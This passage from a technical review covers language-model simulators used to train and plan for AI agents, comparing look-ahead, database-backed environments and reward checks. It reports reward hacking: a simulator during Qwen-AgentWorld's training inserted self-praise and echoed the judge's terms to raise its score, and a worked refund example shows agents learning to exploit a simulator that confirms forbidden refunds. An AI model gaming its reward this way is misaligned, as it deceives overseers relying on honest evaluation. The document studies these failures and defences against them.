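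A separate judge would miss the same errors unless it had information from outside the loop, such as a real shop's rejection. Real data can also fail to correct the simulator if the developers discard failed rollouts, because those contain most of the rejections. *Rollback* avoids this by keeping real failures.

WebEvolver avoids the worst version of the problem because its simulator learns only from pages that real websites returned. *CoMAP* (2026), a later method for language agents, also trains its simulator on real outcomes of the agent's actions before co-evolution begins. DreamGym is closer to a closed loop. Its replay buffer grows during training, which is why *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists it among methods in which the simulator evolves with the agent. The agent practises in the simulator, so the new entries are simulated. If one contains an invented result, the simulator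 may later retrieve it as an example to follow. The buffer still improved DreamGym's agents overall.

The danger that training will reinforce errors is inferred from how the training works. None of these experiments compares how a shared error changes in a closed loop and in one that receives fresh real data.

### A simulator that praised its own output

Training a simulator by reinforcement learning also gives it a reward of its own to hack. This happened during the development of *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

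The simulator's training had three stages. It first learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions and from specialist texts in fields such as law and medicine. The Qwen team largely ignored turns in which a tool repeated its input, because a model learns little about the environment by predicting them. In the second stage, the simulator learned from 7,094 selected examples to reason before predicting an observation. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 recordings, with one prediction from each. Training quickly collapsed when the team had used several predictions from the same recording.

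The reward in this last stage came mainly from a language model judge, which scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on the five dimensions later used in AgentWorldBench. The team multiplied the average by five, so scores ranged from 5 to 25. For some examples, a program also checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.

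The simulator learned to put praise for its own work into the observations, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. The Qwen team does not report how often this happened.

The team took three countermeasures:

- The program-based checks provided a part of the reward that praise could not influence.
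- The judge required an exact match for content with a single correct value, so praise there earned nothing.
- Software extracted the predicted observation from marked tags before passing it to the judge, which kept any praise in the simulator's reasoning out of the judge's view.

These measures probably leave some room for the same behaviour. If the 9-to-1 ratio is a weighting within each score, a passed check adds 2.5 points, and praise that raised the judge's average from 4 to 4.5 would add 2.25, almost enough to make up for a failed check. Only some examples had a check. Extracting the observation does not remove praise that the simulator wrote inside it. The exact-match rule addresses that problem more directly, but it cannot cover content with no single correct value.

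The team also tried two simpler rewards. For the first, a judge decided whether the new prediction was closer to the real observation than an earlier version's was. Training with this reward was slow because the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible. For the second, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This reward barely worked because a judge cannot reliably tell a real observation from a nearly identical prediction.

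Self-praise could be especially harmful in a simulator that trains agents, because an agent that has just called a refund API would take "completed successfully" as confirmation that the refund went through. If a judge rewards the simulator for such phrases, the simulator may produce more invented success messages that agents can exploit. The Qwen team observed self-praise while training the simulator but does not report that any agent learned to exploit it.

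## Does looking ahead in the simulator help?

A simulator can also help an agent after training. Before acting on a live website, the agent can use the simulator to predict where several possible actions would lead, then take the one that looks best. This is called *look-ahead*. Fang and colleagues used WebEvolver's simulator for both training and look-ahead, and look-ahead raised the agent's success rate more than the simulated training data did.

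The idea is older than WebEvolver. In RAP, a 2023 method, one language model both chose actions and predicted their results. In 2024, WebDreamer and *Web Agents with World Models* applied look-ahead to websites. WebDreamer prompts a general model to describe in words what an action would do. *Web Agents with World Models* trains a model to do this. According to *Seer* (2026), the trained model describes only what would change on the page, so it doesn't have to write out the full HTML.

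### How look-ahead works

WebEvolver's version repeats five steps:

1. The agent proposes up to three actions for the current page. The first is its normal choice. Fine-tuning has made its choices very predictable, so for the others the researchers raise the temperature and tell it to propose something different.
2. The simulator predicts the page that would follow each action. If the depth d is 2 or more, the agent chooses a next action on the predicted page and the simulator predicts another page, until each rollout has d simulated pages.
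3. GPT-4o reads each rollout and gives the first action a score of 0 if it looks wrong, 0.5 if it is on track and 1 if it completes the task.
4. The agent takes the highest-scoring action on the real website.
5. The real page loads, and the agent starts again from there.

In symbols, the agent chooses

a* = argmax over a of Score(τ̂(a, d))

where τ̂(a, d) is the simulated rollout that begins with action a and runs for d steps.

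With three candidates and a depth of 2, each real action takes at least 15 model calls: three to propose actions, six to predict pages, three to choose the next actions and three to score the results. If the agent also tried three actions on every simulated page, a depth of 3 would require 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 simulated pages for each real action. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off: shallow look-ahead needs little computation but is short-sighted, while the computation needed for deep searches grows exponentially.

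*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rules out such searches for agents that pay for their tools, because a tool call can contain almost any text and each simulated step takes time. Its method instead simulates a single rollout to estimate which tools the agent will need. For that estimate, the simulator has to get the format of a stock quote right, for example, but not the price.

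The simulator will still make mistakes during a long task, but Step 5 stops them from building up because the agent replaces the simulator's predictions with a real page after every action. At 95% accuracy per page, a two-page look-ahead is free of errors about 90% of the time, compared with the 36% calculated earlier for a 20-step rollout. However, the real page comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. For example, a confirmation page can show that the agent bought the wrong kettle, but only after the agent has paid for it.

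### Why the highest score is often too high

Choosing the highest score favours actions whose results the simulator or the scorer overestimates. Suppose action A would complete a task 60% of the time and action B 50% of the time. The scores are right on average, but each is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Score for A | Score for B | Chosen action | Its score | Its real success rate |
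|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | A | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | A | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | A | 0.4 | 60% |

The chosen action has an average score of 0.675 but succeeds only 57.5% of the time. Neither action's score is too high on average, but an action is more likely to be chosen when its score is too high. Adding a third action that also succeeds 50% of the time raises the chosen action's average score to 0.71 and lowers its real success rate to 56%.

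Look-ahead can still help, depending on how the agent would choose without it. An agent that picked A or B at random would succeed 55% of the time, so it would gain from look-ahead. An agent that already picked A more than three times out of four would do better without it.

Persistent errors are more harmful than random ones. In the earlier refund example, the real shop rejects every immediate refund, but the simulator confirms 90% of them. The proper procedure succeeds only 60% of the time in the simulator. If the agent simulates each option once, scores success as 1 and failure as 0, and breaks ties at random, it will choose the immediate refund 65% of the time. The exploit took about 17 updates to become that common in training. With look-ahead, it is that common from the start, although only when the agent proposes an immediate refund as an option. After the real shop rejects the refund,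 the agent can try the proper procedure.

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a bias of this kind in its web simulator, which tends to predict overly optimistic results that suit the agent's action. This optimism is likely to make good and bad actions look more alike, because there is more room to overrate a bad action than a good one. The ranking would stay the same if the simulator were equally optimistic about every action.

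### Results on live websites

Fang and colleagues added look-ahead to the finished WebEvolver agent. They also tested WebDreamer's method on the same agent, using GPT-4o to predict and score the outcomes.

| Look-ahead | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49% | 22.64% |
| WebDreamer's method | 44.61% | 22.64% |
| WebEvolver's simulator, depth 1 | 46.24% | 28.30% |
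| WebEvolver's simulator, depth 2 | 51.37% | 24.53% |

On WebVoyager, the agent completed about 42 more tasks with a look-ahead depth of 2 than with no look-ahead. This gain of 8.9 points is nearly three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The other differences are less certain. With a depth of 1, the agent completed about eight more tasks on WebVoyager than WebDreamer's method did, and it completed 15 tasks on Mind2Web-Live, compared with 13 at a depth of 2.

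Results for individual websites vary widely. On Google Maps, the agent succeeded on 46% of tasks without look-ahead, 68% at depth 1 and 44% at depth 2. On the Cambridge Dictionary site, the figures were 53%, 33% and 63%. Each site has only a little over 40 tasks, and there is no obvious reason why looking one page ahead in a dictionary should lower the success rate and looking two pages ahead should raise it.

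The simulator becomes much less accurate the further ahead it predicts. GPT-4o gave the first predicted page an overall rating of 72.86 out of 100, the second 52.32 and the third 45.27. Fang and colleagues report diminishing returns from looking ahead to a depth of 3, which fits this decline.

Depth 2 also did better than depth 1 on WebVoyager, which is harder to explain because the second simulated page is already much less accurate than the first. A rough prediction may be enough to rule out a bad action. If the agent is looking for a kettle and considers clicking "Careers", the simulator can get every job advert wrong and still show that there are no kettles there. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

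GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had completed each task. Actions that GPT-4o scores highly may lead to rollouts that it is more likely to pass, whether or not the task is complete. WebDreamer's method used the same scorer and judge and gained only 2.1 points, so using GPT-4o in both roles probably doesn't explain the whole gain at depth 2. A useful control would have been to let GPT-4o choose among the three actions without seeing the simulated pages.

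### When look-ahead gains little

Xiao and colleagues trained their simulator on more than a million recorded rollouts, far more than WebEvolver used, but found much smaller gains from look-ahead. They tested look-ahead on MiniWob++, a set of short web exercises on which the agent scored 64.3% without it. The table shows how the score changed with three candidate actions and different models as simulator and scorer. The scorer either rated each outcome separately or compared outcomes in pairs.

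| Simulator | Scorer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, separately | −0.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, separately | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o, in pairs | +0.2 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o, in pairs | +1.2 |
| WebWorld | GPT-5, in pairs | +3.2 |

The 64.3% matches GPT-4o's score elsewhere in the paper, where it has a standard error of 1.9 points. The first four changes could therefore easily be due to chance, and the last is not conclusive either. If the differences are real, the scorer mattered more than the simulator. Switching the scorer from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 2 points, while switching the simulator from GPT-5 to WebWorld added 1.

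More elaborate searches did no better than looking ahead at every step, which gained 1.2 points. A tree search gained 1.1 points. Looking ahead only when the agent was unsure also gained 1.2 points, so many of the simulations run at every step were probably unnecessary. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier planning methods for simulating before every decision without letting the agent skip the simulation.

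Xiao and colleagues conclude that simulators are more valuable for producing training data than for looking ahead. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,000 rollouts made with WebWorld, its MiniWob++ score rose from 54.9% to 63.2%. However, that agent started almost ten points lower than the one they used for look-ahead, so it had more room to improve. MiniWob++ tasks also take only about four steps, which leaves few future steps to simulate.

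An accurate simulator may not help if the agent uses it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving nine models a simulator that exactly copied the environment, where they could try out actions. Each model could choose when to use it. The tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation through household scenes and control of a robot arm.

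Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Llama-4-Maverick, which used it in nearly every task, fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on one of the puzzles, but its overall average rose by only one point. Requiring models to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task. Models often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to simulate only the action they already preferred, to confirm it.

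Tasks with more simulations had lower success rates, but this is weak evidence that simulating is harmful, because models may simulate more when a task is hard. The comparison with and without the simulator is better evidence, but it covers visual tasks and models no newer than GPT-5, so we can learn little from it about how current agents would do on websites. WebEvolver's procedure also avoids some of these problems, because it always compares several actions and doesn't let the agent decide when to stop simulating.

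### Checking a single action

Some developers use the simulator only to check an action the agent has already chosen. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues did this in WebShop, where a purchase is irreversible and ends the episode. The agent simulates a purchase before making it, buys if the simulator predicts success, and otherwise continues shopping.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 |
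|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o gained 5.5 percentage points. Its percentages match 32 and 38 successes in 109 attempts, so the gain was probably only six tasks. But all seven agents improved at every limit on the number of checks, so the checks probably had some effect. Allowing more checks didn't always help, and Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks give the agent more chances to reason badly.

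Checking a purchase is also easier for the simulator than simulating a whole shop. By the time the agent wants to buy, the transcript already contains real search results and a real product page, so the simulator only has to predict whether that product is the right one. Some of the gain may have come from making the agent shop for longer. Blocking purchases at random would have tested this.

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained one small model both to write tool calls and to predict their results. The model writes k possible calls, estimates the probability that each will succeed, and sends only the most promising one. They argue that this suits actions such as payments, which an agent can't try several times to see what works.

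On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the model's average score across categories rose from 85.8% with one candidate call to 88.2% with two and 90.7% with 64. When the model could also refuse if no call seemed likely enough to succeed, about 94.5% of the calls it sent were correct. It refused 24% of requests with one candidate and 13% with 64.

However, the model learned to predict whether the leaderboard's checker, which knows the right answer, would mark the call as correct, rather than what the tool would return. A real airline's API, by contrast, accepts any valid booking, including one for the wrong day. The tests also covered only single calls, so the model had no earlier actions to keep track of.

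The model's predictions were also too optimistic. It recognised fewer than half of the calls that would fail, which means it approved too many bad calls. The paper wrongly describes this result as refusing too many good ones. Choosing the highest probability among 64 candidates makes such mistakes more likely to matter, for the reason shown in the example with actions A and B.

### Judging the decision without simulating the result

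Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, argue that predicting a tool's response is the wrong goal when the agent can call the real tool. Search results and terminal output depend on details the model doesn't have access to, and a simulated response may add false evidence. They think agents more often fail because they treat a guess as fact or stick to a plan the evidence has contradicted.

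The AEWM model reads the agent's reasoning and proposed action before the agent acts. It labels the step *critical* if it makes necessary progress, *exploratory* if it reduces uncertainty, or *noisy* if it is unlikely to lead to progress. It leaves critical and exploratory steps unchanged and rewrites the reasoning and action of noisy ones. The agent then carries out the action in the real environment and continues from the real response.

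AEWM raised the average scores of three Qwen agents by 6.6 to 13.3 points across six benchmarks of web research, terminal work and programming. Those averages were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the best alternative. The smallest agents gained most, probably in part because AEWM is a larger model and replaces some of their decisions with its own. When the 35-billion-parameter agent did AEWM's job itself, without AEWM's training, its score fell from 40.9% to 39.3% on a web research test and from 37.1% to 30.7% on a terminal test, but rose slightly on a programming test.

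These results show that a trained second model can improve an agent's decisions without predicting any observations. The experiment didn't test whether this works better than look-ahead, because none of the alternatives simulated the results of actions.

In one alternative, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose among three proposed actions at each step without seeing any simulated outcomes. This raised the average score from 28.5% to 35.1% for the smallest agent and from 42.2% to 45.4% for the largest. Part of WebEvolver's gain could therefore have come from letting GPT-4o choose among three actions, whatever the simulated pages contained.

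### Look-ahead does not correct training

Look-ahead affects the agent's decisions while it is in use, but it doesn't change the training rewards or the habits the agent learned from them. After 30 updates in the refund example, the agent requests an immediate refund 99% of the time, so all three of its candidate actions may be versions of that request. If the same faulty simulator does the look-ahead, it will usually predict that the refund goes through. A more accurate simulator could give the request a low score, but the agent would still have to propose something better, and after training it rarely proposes the proper procedure.

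## How can training be protected from the simulator's errors?

Safeguards have to be in place during training, because an agent that has learned to exploit a simulator rarely tries anything else afterwards. The most thorough safeguard is to use a program and a database to track what each action changes, which is the part of the simulation a language model does worst. The model can usually write a convincing reply, but it often loses track of those changes. Developers who keep the simulator can still check the reward against other information, limit how far rollouts depend on the simulator, and test the agent outside it.

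### Letting a program keep the records

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications for agents to practise in, such as shops, banks and booking systems. Their method has five steps:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 generates 1,000 scenarios. A filter keeps applications that create and change records and rejects sites that mainly show content, such as news.
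2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario.
3. It designs a database that can support the tasks and fills it with sample records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs an orders table with a status column.
4. It specifies the tools and writes the program that runs them. An average program has about 2,000 lines and 35 tools.
5. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an agent's attempt.

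The system runs each piece of code and sends any error message back to GPT-5, which gets up to five attempts to fix the code. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

In the refund example, order 5531 would still be fictional, but its delivery status would exist before the agent asked for it, and a second refund call would run on the record as changed by the first.

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, build environments in a similar way but also test how the tools behave. They infer suitable applications from existing collections of tool-use tasks, and a language model writes each one as a Python program. Another model sends the program 100 test calls, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that does not exist. A third model reads the tool's code, its reply and the change in state, and judges whether the call worked as it should. They discard environments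 in which fewer than 85% of the calls pass, leaving 191.

*LOGIGEN* puts the rules in the database as *triggers*, which run automatically whenever a record changes. If only the refund tool checks whether an order is in transit, a more general tool for editing orders might bypass the check. A trigger on the orders table would block the change whichever tool was used. *LOGIGEN* also starts many tasks one step away from a rule's limit, so agents regularly encounter the rejections that simulators trained on successful calls tend to leave out.

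### Better state changes or better rewards?

Wang and colleagues compared training in their environments with training in a language model simulator. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in 526 of the environments. They also trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 simulating the tools' responses. They tested each agent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, τ²-Bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers.

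The agents trained with databases scored higher than the simulator-trained agents in all nine comparisons. In four of the nine, the simulator-trained agent scored lower than the untrained model.

However, the simulator had no database for code to inspect, so the reward presumably differed as well as the dynamics. Another experiment in the paper helps to separate their effects, because it kept the databases and changed only the reward. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

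| Environment | Reward | Function-calling leaderboard | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 simulator | No database to check | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Database | Judge reads the transcript | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Database | Code checks the database | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Database | Judge reads the transcript and the code's findings | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

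When the judge read only the transcript, agents trained with databases did about as well as those trained in the simulator. Most of the database-trained agents' advantage appeared only when the judge also received evidence from the database. In this experiment, the database may have helped mainly by allowing a better reward. Differences of one or two points are too small to rank the other methods.

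Other comparisons are less favourable to code. In the tests by Tang and colleagues described earlier, TRUSTEE's simulator trained the larger of two agents better than EnvScaler did, though not the smaller one. Wang and colleagues found that EnvScaler raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score on τ²-Bench from 26.4% to 39.4%, compared with 33.5% for their own method. However, it lowered the agent's leaderboard score from 53.8% to 36.8%. Both sets of results come from competitors of EnvScaler. They suggest that how well an environment trains agents depends on the choice of tasks as well as on consistent state changes.

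The evidence on speed also conflicts. Wang and colleagues argue that programs are faster because a simulator needs a model call at every step, but Tang and colleagues found that training took much longer with EnvScaler than with their simulator.

### What programs leave out or get wrong

A database with a hundred or so sample records can represent a small shop but not the web. *Agent World Model* therefore leaves out information retrieval and browser tasks. Li and colleagues describe two systems that generate whole websites. InfiniteWeb writes working sites from short specifications, and AutoWebWorld defines each site as a fixed set of states and the permitted moves between them. Both can reproduce how a site works, but not the variety of pages that a search engine would return.

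Developers can use programs to handle the records and a language model to play the customer, as *EnvScaler* and *LOGIGEN* do. The simulated customer still needs the variety discussed in the section on simulated users. Where no program is available, developers can partly make up for it by giving the simulator an explicit state to update, as *EnvSimBench* did.

Generated programs also have bugs. Wang and colleagues used two language models to check 100 of their environments. GPT-5.1 flagged bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%, though many affected only unusual inputs. The bugs made 12% to 14% of tasks impossible, compared with 47% to 57% in EnvScaler's environments. During training, about 4% of rollouts hit an environment error.

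Crashes and impossible tasks waste training time, but a bug that accepts a forbidden action can teach the agent an exploit. *Agent World Model*'s automatic corrections are triggered by error messages, so they would not fix a shop program that runs without errors but refunds orders still in transit. In the worked example, where the simulator confirmed 90% of such refunds, the exploit reached half of all rollouts after about 15 updates. If a program accepted every such refund, this would take about 11 updates.

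But the bug would probably affect only one shop, while a language model may apply the same mistaken rule in every shop it simulates. An agent that trains in 526 separately written programs should therefore have less opportunity to learn a general habit from any one bug. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not measure whether agents learned to exploit bugs.

### Three ways to check a refund

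A *free-form judge* reads the transcript and gives an overall verdict. With a *checklist*, the judge answers specific yes-or-no questions about the transcript. A *final-state check* uses code to examine the records after the rollout.

| Check | An immediate refund on an order in transit | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form judge | May pass if the simulator confirms the refund | Accepting false statements in the transcript |
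| Checklist | Loses credit for skipping the lookup and the cancellation | Failing a valid method that the list does not cover |
| Final-state check | Fails if a correct program keeps the records | Missing a condition, or failing another valid result |

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, trained an agent with checklists in an environment where a language model simulated more than 5,000 tools. GPT-5 wrote a list for each turn of an existing dialogue, at a cost of about $0.10 per dialogue. Each item has a question, conditions for passing, a weight and any other items that must pass first. The reward for a rollout with L turns is

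R = (1/L) Σₜ Σᵢ wₜᵢ zₜᵢ

where zₜᵢ is 1 if item i in turn t passes and 0 otherwise, and the weights w in each turn add up to 1.

Suppose the refund checklist gives 0.3 for looking up the order, 0.3 for calling the cancellation tool and 0.4 for a confirmed refund. An agent that skips straight to the refund, and gets it confirmed 90% of the time, earns an average of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. An agent that always follows the proper procedure, and gets the refund 60% of the time, averages 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.84. The proper procedure now earns more than the exploit, although the simulator still makes the same mistake. The first two items protect the reward because they concern the agent's own calls, which the transcript records correctly. The confirmation comes from the simulator, so that item can still reward a false success.

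*CM2* also limits what the simulator has to invent. If the agent makes exactly the same tool call as in the original dialogue, it gets the recorded reply, and the simulator answers only the other calls. The user's messages also come from the recording, so the agent can't learn wording that wins over a simulated customer. But a recorded customer can't react to anything new the agent writes. The recorded tool replies are also only as accurate as their source, and a language model wrote the original dialogues.

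Agents trained with *CM2* did better on benchmarks outside the simulator than agents fine-tuned on the same 8,000 dialogues. Average success on τ²-Bench was 26.8% with *CM2* and 18.4% with fine-tuning, and the scores on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks were 36.5% and 26.8%. These results show that reinforcement learning with a checklist can work in a simulated environment, but not that the checklist was better than a free-form judge, because the training methods also differed.

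Zhang and colleagues also tried assigning the reward to individual steps or turns instead of the whole rollout. Agents rewarded at each step improved fastest, but their training also collapsed earliest. The researchers attribute this to noise from the simulated tools and the judge. The checklist reward itself fell during the collapse, which fits noise better than exploitation, since an agent that exploits the simulator would keep its reward high.

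A final-state check can test selected conditions or compare the whole database with a target. *EnvScaler* writes a separate test for each condition and uses the share of tests passed as the reward. For a refund, the tests might require the order to be marked as refunded and the payment log to contain one new entry. They could miss an unwanted change, such as a refund on a different order. *LOGIGEN* compares the whole database with a target and counts every row that differs, ignoring technical details such as timestamps. This would catch the extra refund, but it would also fail an acceptable solution that differs from the target. *LOGIGEN* also reduces the agent's reward whenever the database rejects a forbidden change, which gives the agent a reason to check the order before trying to change it.

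The experiment with three rewards suggests that code and judges can correct each other's errors. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The later calls succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the original event in the database had not changed. Code alone, on the other hand, can fail an agent for a fault in the environment. With GPT-5.1 as the combined judge, 91% of sampled rollouts received the same pass-or-fail verdict in all five trials. This consistency doesn't establish that the verdicts were accurate, because a judge could make the same mistake five times.

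### A correct check on an invented record

Checking the final state with code doesn't help if a language model also writes that state. Suppose the code passes a rollout only if the order is marked as refunded and the delivery as cancelled. If developers ask the simulator for the final record, it may write both, because it has already confirmed the refund and a refunded order would normally have no delivery pending. The code correctly finds that the record meets the conditions, and the agent receives a reward for something the real shop would have rejected.

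The check adds independent information only if the state comes from a source other than the simulator. This limitation is serious because the models tested in *EnvSimBench* usually got the new state wrong when a call changed it. Developers who can't run the shop's software could write a small program to store the most important records and apply the main rules. For refunds, the program would need to track the order's status, the delivery and the payment. The simulator would still write product descriptions and messages.

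### Relying on the simulator for fewer steps

Some safeguards come from research on robots and physical control. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) in *When to Trust Your Model*. The agent collects states from the real environment. The simulator starts from one of these states and predicts only a few steps, so its errors have little time to build up. A learned estimate of future reward replaces the rest of the simulated episode.

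At 95% accuracy per step, a three-step rollout has no errors 86% of the time. Two earlier results give some support for applying MBPO's idea of short rollouts from real states to text. Long simulated rollouts did worst in the text game *Detective*, and real search results at the start helped in the simulated shop. Neither experiment tested MBPO's full method. If an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, training would also need a reliable way to score unfinished rollouts.

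Shorter rollouts do not prevent errors at the first step. If a rollout starts from a real order in transit, the simulator can still confirm a forbidden refund at the next step, because the starting state includes the correct delivery status but not the rule against refunding orders in transit.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward where the simulator is uncertain. Their method trains an agent from recorded data alone, using

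r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r̂ is the simulated reward, u estimates the simulator's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *MOPO* estimates u from several neural networks trained to predict the same environment. If u is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error, a suitable λ makes the penalised score a cautious estimate of real performance.

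In text environments, developers could ask several different models what happens after each action and subtract a penalty λu from the reward, where u is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If λ = 1 and two of five models reject the immediate refund, the penalty is 0.4, which lowers the exploit's average reward from 0.9 to 0.5. If the models agree about the proper procedure, that procedure still earns 0.6, more than the exploit.

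A penalty for simulator uncertainty needs a measure that distinguishes ignorance from ordinary variation. A real cancellation may succeed on some days and fail on others, so a good simulator's repeated answers should vary too, and penalising that variation would discourage the agent from following the proper procedure. If several models share a false belief, they agree with one another, so a penalty based on their disagreement would be zero even though the simulation is wrong. Too large a penalty can also do harm, as when Singh's robot learned to end episodes immediately. DreamGym, ZeroSearch, TRUSTEE and Simia-RL all train without such a penalty, so for language simulators it is best seen as a proposal.

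### Starting near the critical moment

*WoVR* adapts short rollouts to robots, using a simulator that generates video instead of language. It describes cases in which the simulator shows a successful grasp but the real robot fails. In a long rollout, small errors in the early frames can lead to such a false success before the robot reaches the object.

*WoVR* therefore starts some rollouts just before the point where the original policy typically fails. The simulator receives the first frame of the episode, which fixes the general scene, and four recent frames from a real recording. It has to predict the difficult moment but not everything that led up to it. The researchers choose one starting time for each task in advance. This takes little effort, but the chosen time will suit some recordings better than others.

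*WoVR* reports tests on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks run by a physics program. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5% for policies that began with one demonstration per task. With the same 2,500 recorded episodes for each group of tasks, reinforcement learning without a learned simulator reached 44.6%, and an earlier video-simulator method 50.9%. On real robots, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, with 30 trials for each of three tasks per arm.

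The starting points accounted for only a small part of this improvement. On the two groups of tasks where the researchers tested them separately, the full method averaged 82.5%, compared with 79.7% when every rollout began at the start of the episode. Retraining the simulator on the improved policy's behaviour had a larger effect, and the average without it was 77.5%.

In the refund example, the equivalent method would start from real conversations in which an agent has just found out that an order is in transit. The agent would get much more practice at the decision that matters, but it would also encounter the simulator's worst error more often. The method would therefore need a source of correct rejections, such as the shop's test system.

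### Testing outside the simulator

*WoVR*'s training curves show how a simulator can become misleading. Before the researchers retrained the simulator, the policy's success rate there kept rising while its success rate in the physics program lagged behind. The gap narrowed after retraining. A lag is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting the simulator's errors than a fall in real performance would be, but simulated scores alone would not have revealed it.

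Developers can look for the same pattern by regularly testing the agent in the real environment. A simple rule would be to stop when

Ŝ − R̂ > 2√(R̂(1 − R̂)/n)

where Ŝ is the success rate in many simulated rollouts, R̂ is the success rate in n real ones, and the right-hand side is twice the standard error of R̂. In the worked example, simulated success after ten updates is 65% and real success is 50%. With 100 real rollouts, the threshold is about 10 points, so the rule would probably stop training. After five updates, the gap is only about 4 points, and the test would probably miss it.

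Developers should watch for a widening gap between an agent's scores in the simulator and in the real environment. A constant gap may only mean that the simulator was easier from the start. Developers should also keep some real tasks for a final test and not use them to choose a checkpoint, because the best score among many checkpoints is likely to be partly luck.

Replaying successful rollouts can reveal the exploit earlier than comparing success rates, because every failed replay shows a specific disagreement between the simulator and a test copy of the shop. Developers would sample rollouts that earned high rewards, recreate their starting conditions in the test copy and repeat the agent's actions. In the worked example, false successes make up 1.5% of rewarded rollouts at the start, about 6% after five updates and 23% after ten. The chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one false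 success is 26% at the start, 73% after five updates and over 99% after ten.

*From Word to World* used replays of this kind to evaluate language simulators, but not to decide when to stop training. For a replay to work, the test shop must contain the same order, and its reference numbers will differ from those the simulator made up. A rollout may therefore fail even if the agent's decision was right, so someone has to inspect the failures. Replaying refunds in a live shop would move real money.

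If there is no test copy of the real system, developers can test the agent in a different simulator from the one it trained in. *LOGIGEN* exposed a weakness this way by testing with a different simulated customer. A lower score in the second simulator is a warning that the agent may have been exploiting errors in the first. An equal score doesn't rule this out, because the two simulators may share an error.

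Developers could also alternate between simulators during training. If one of three simulators confirms 90% of immediate refunds and the other two reject them all, the exploit earns an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the proper procedure. If two of the three make the mistake, the exploit also earns 0.6, and training no longer favours the proper procedure.

Automatic stopping is still a proposal for language simulators, and even *WoVR* retrained its simulator at a planned point rather than in response to a measured gap. Stopping also does not correct the simulator's error. In the worked example, real success is highest before training begins, so returning to the best checkpoint would discard all the training. The developers would have to correct the rule for orders in transit before continuing, then replay new successes to check whether the agent had found another error.
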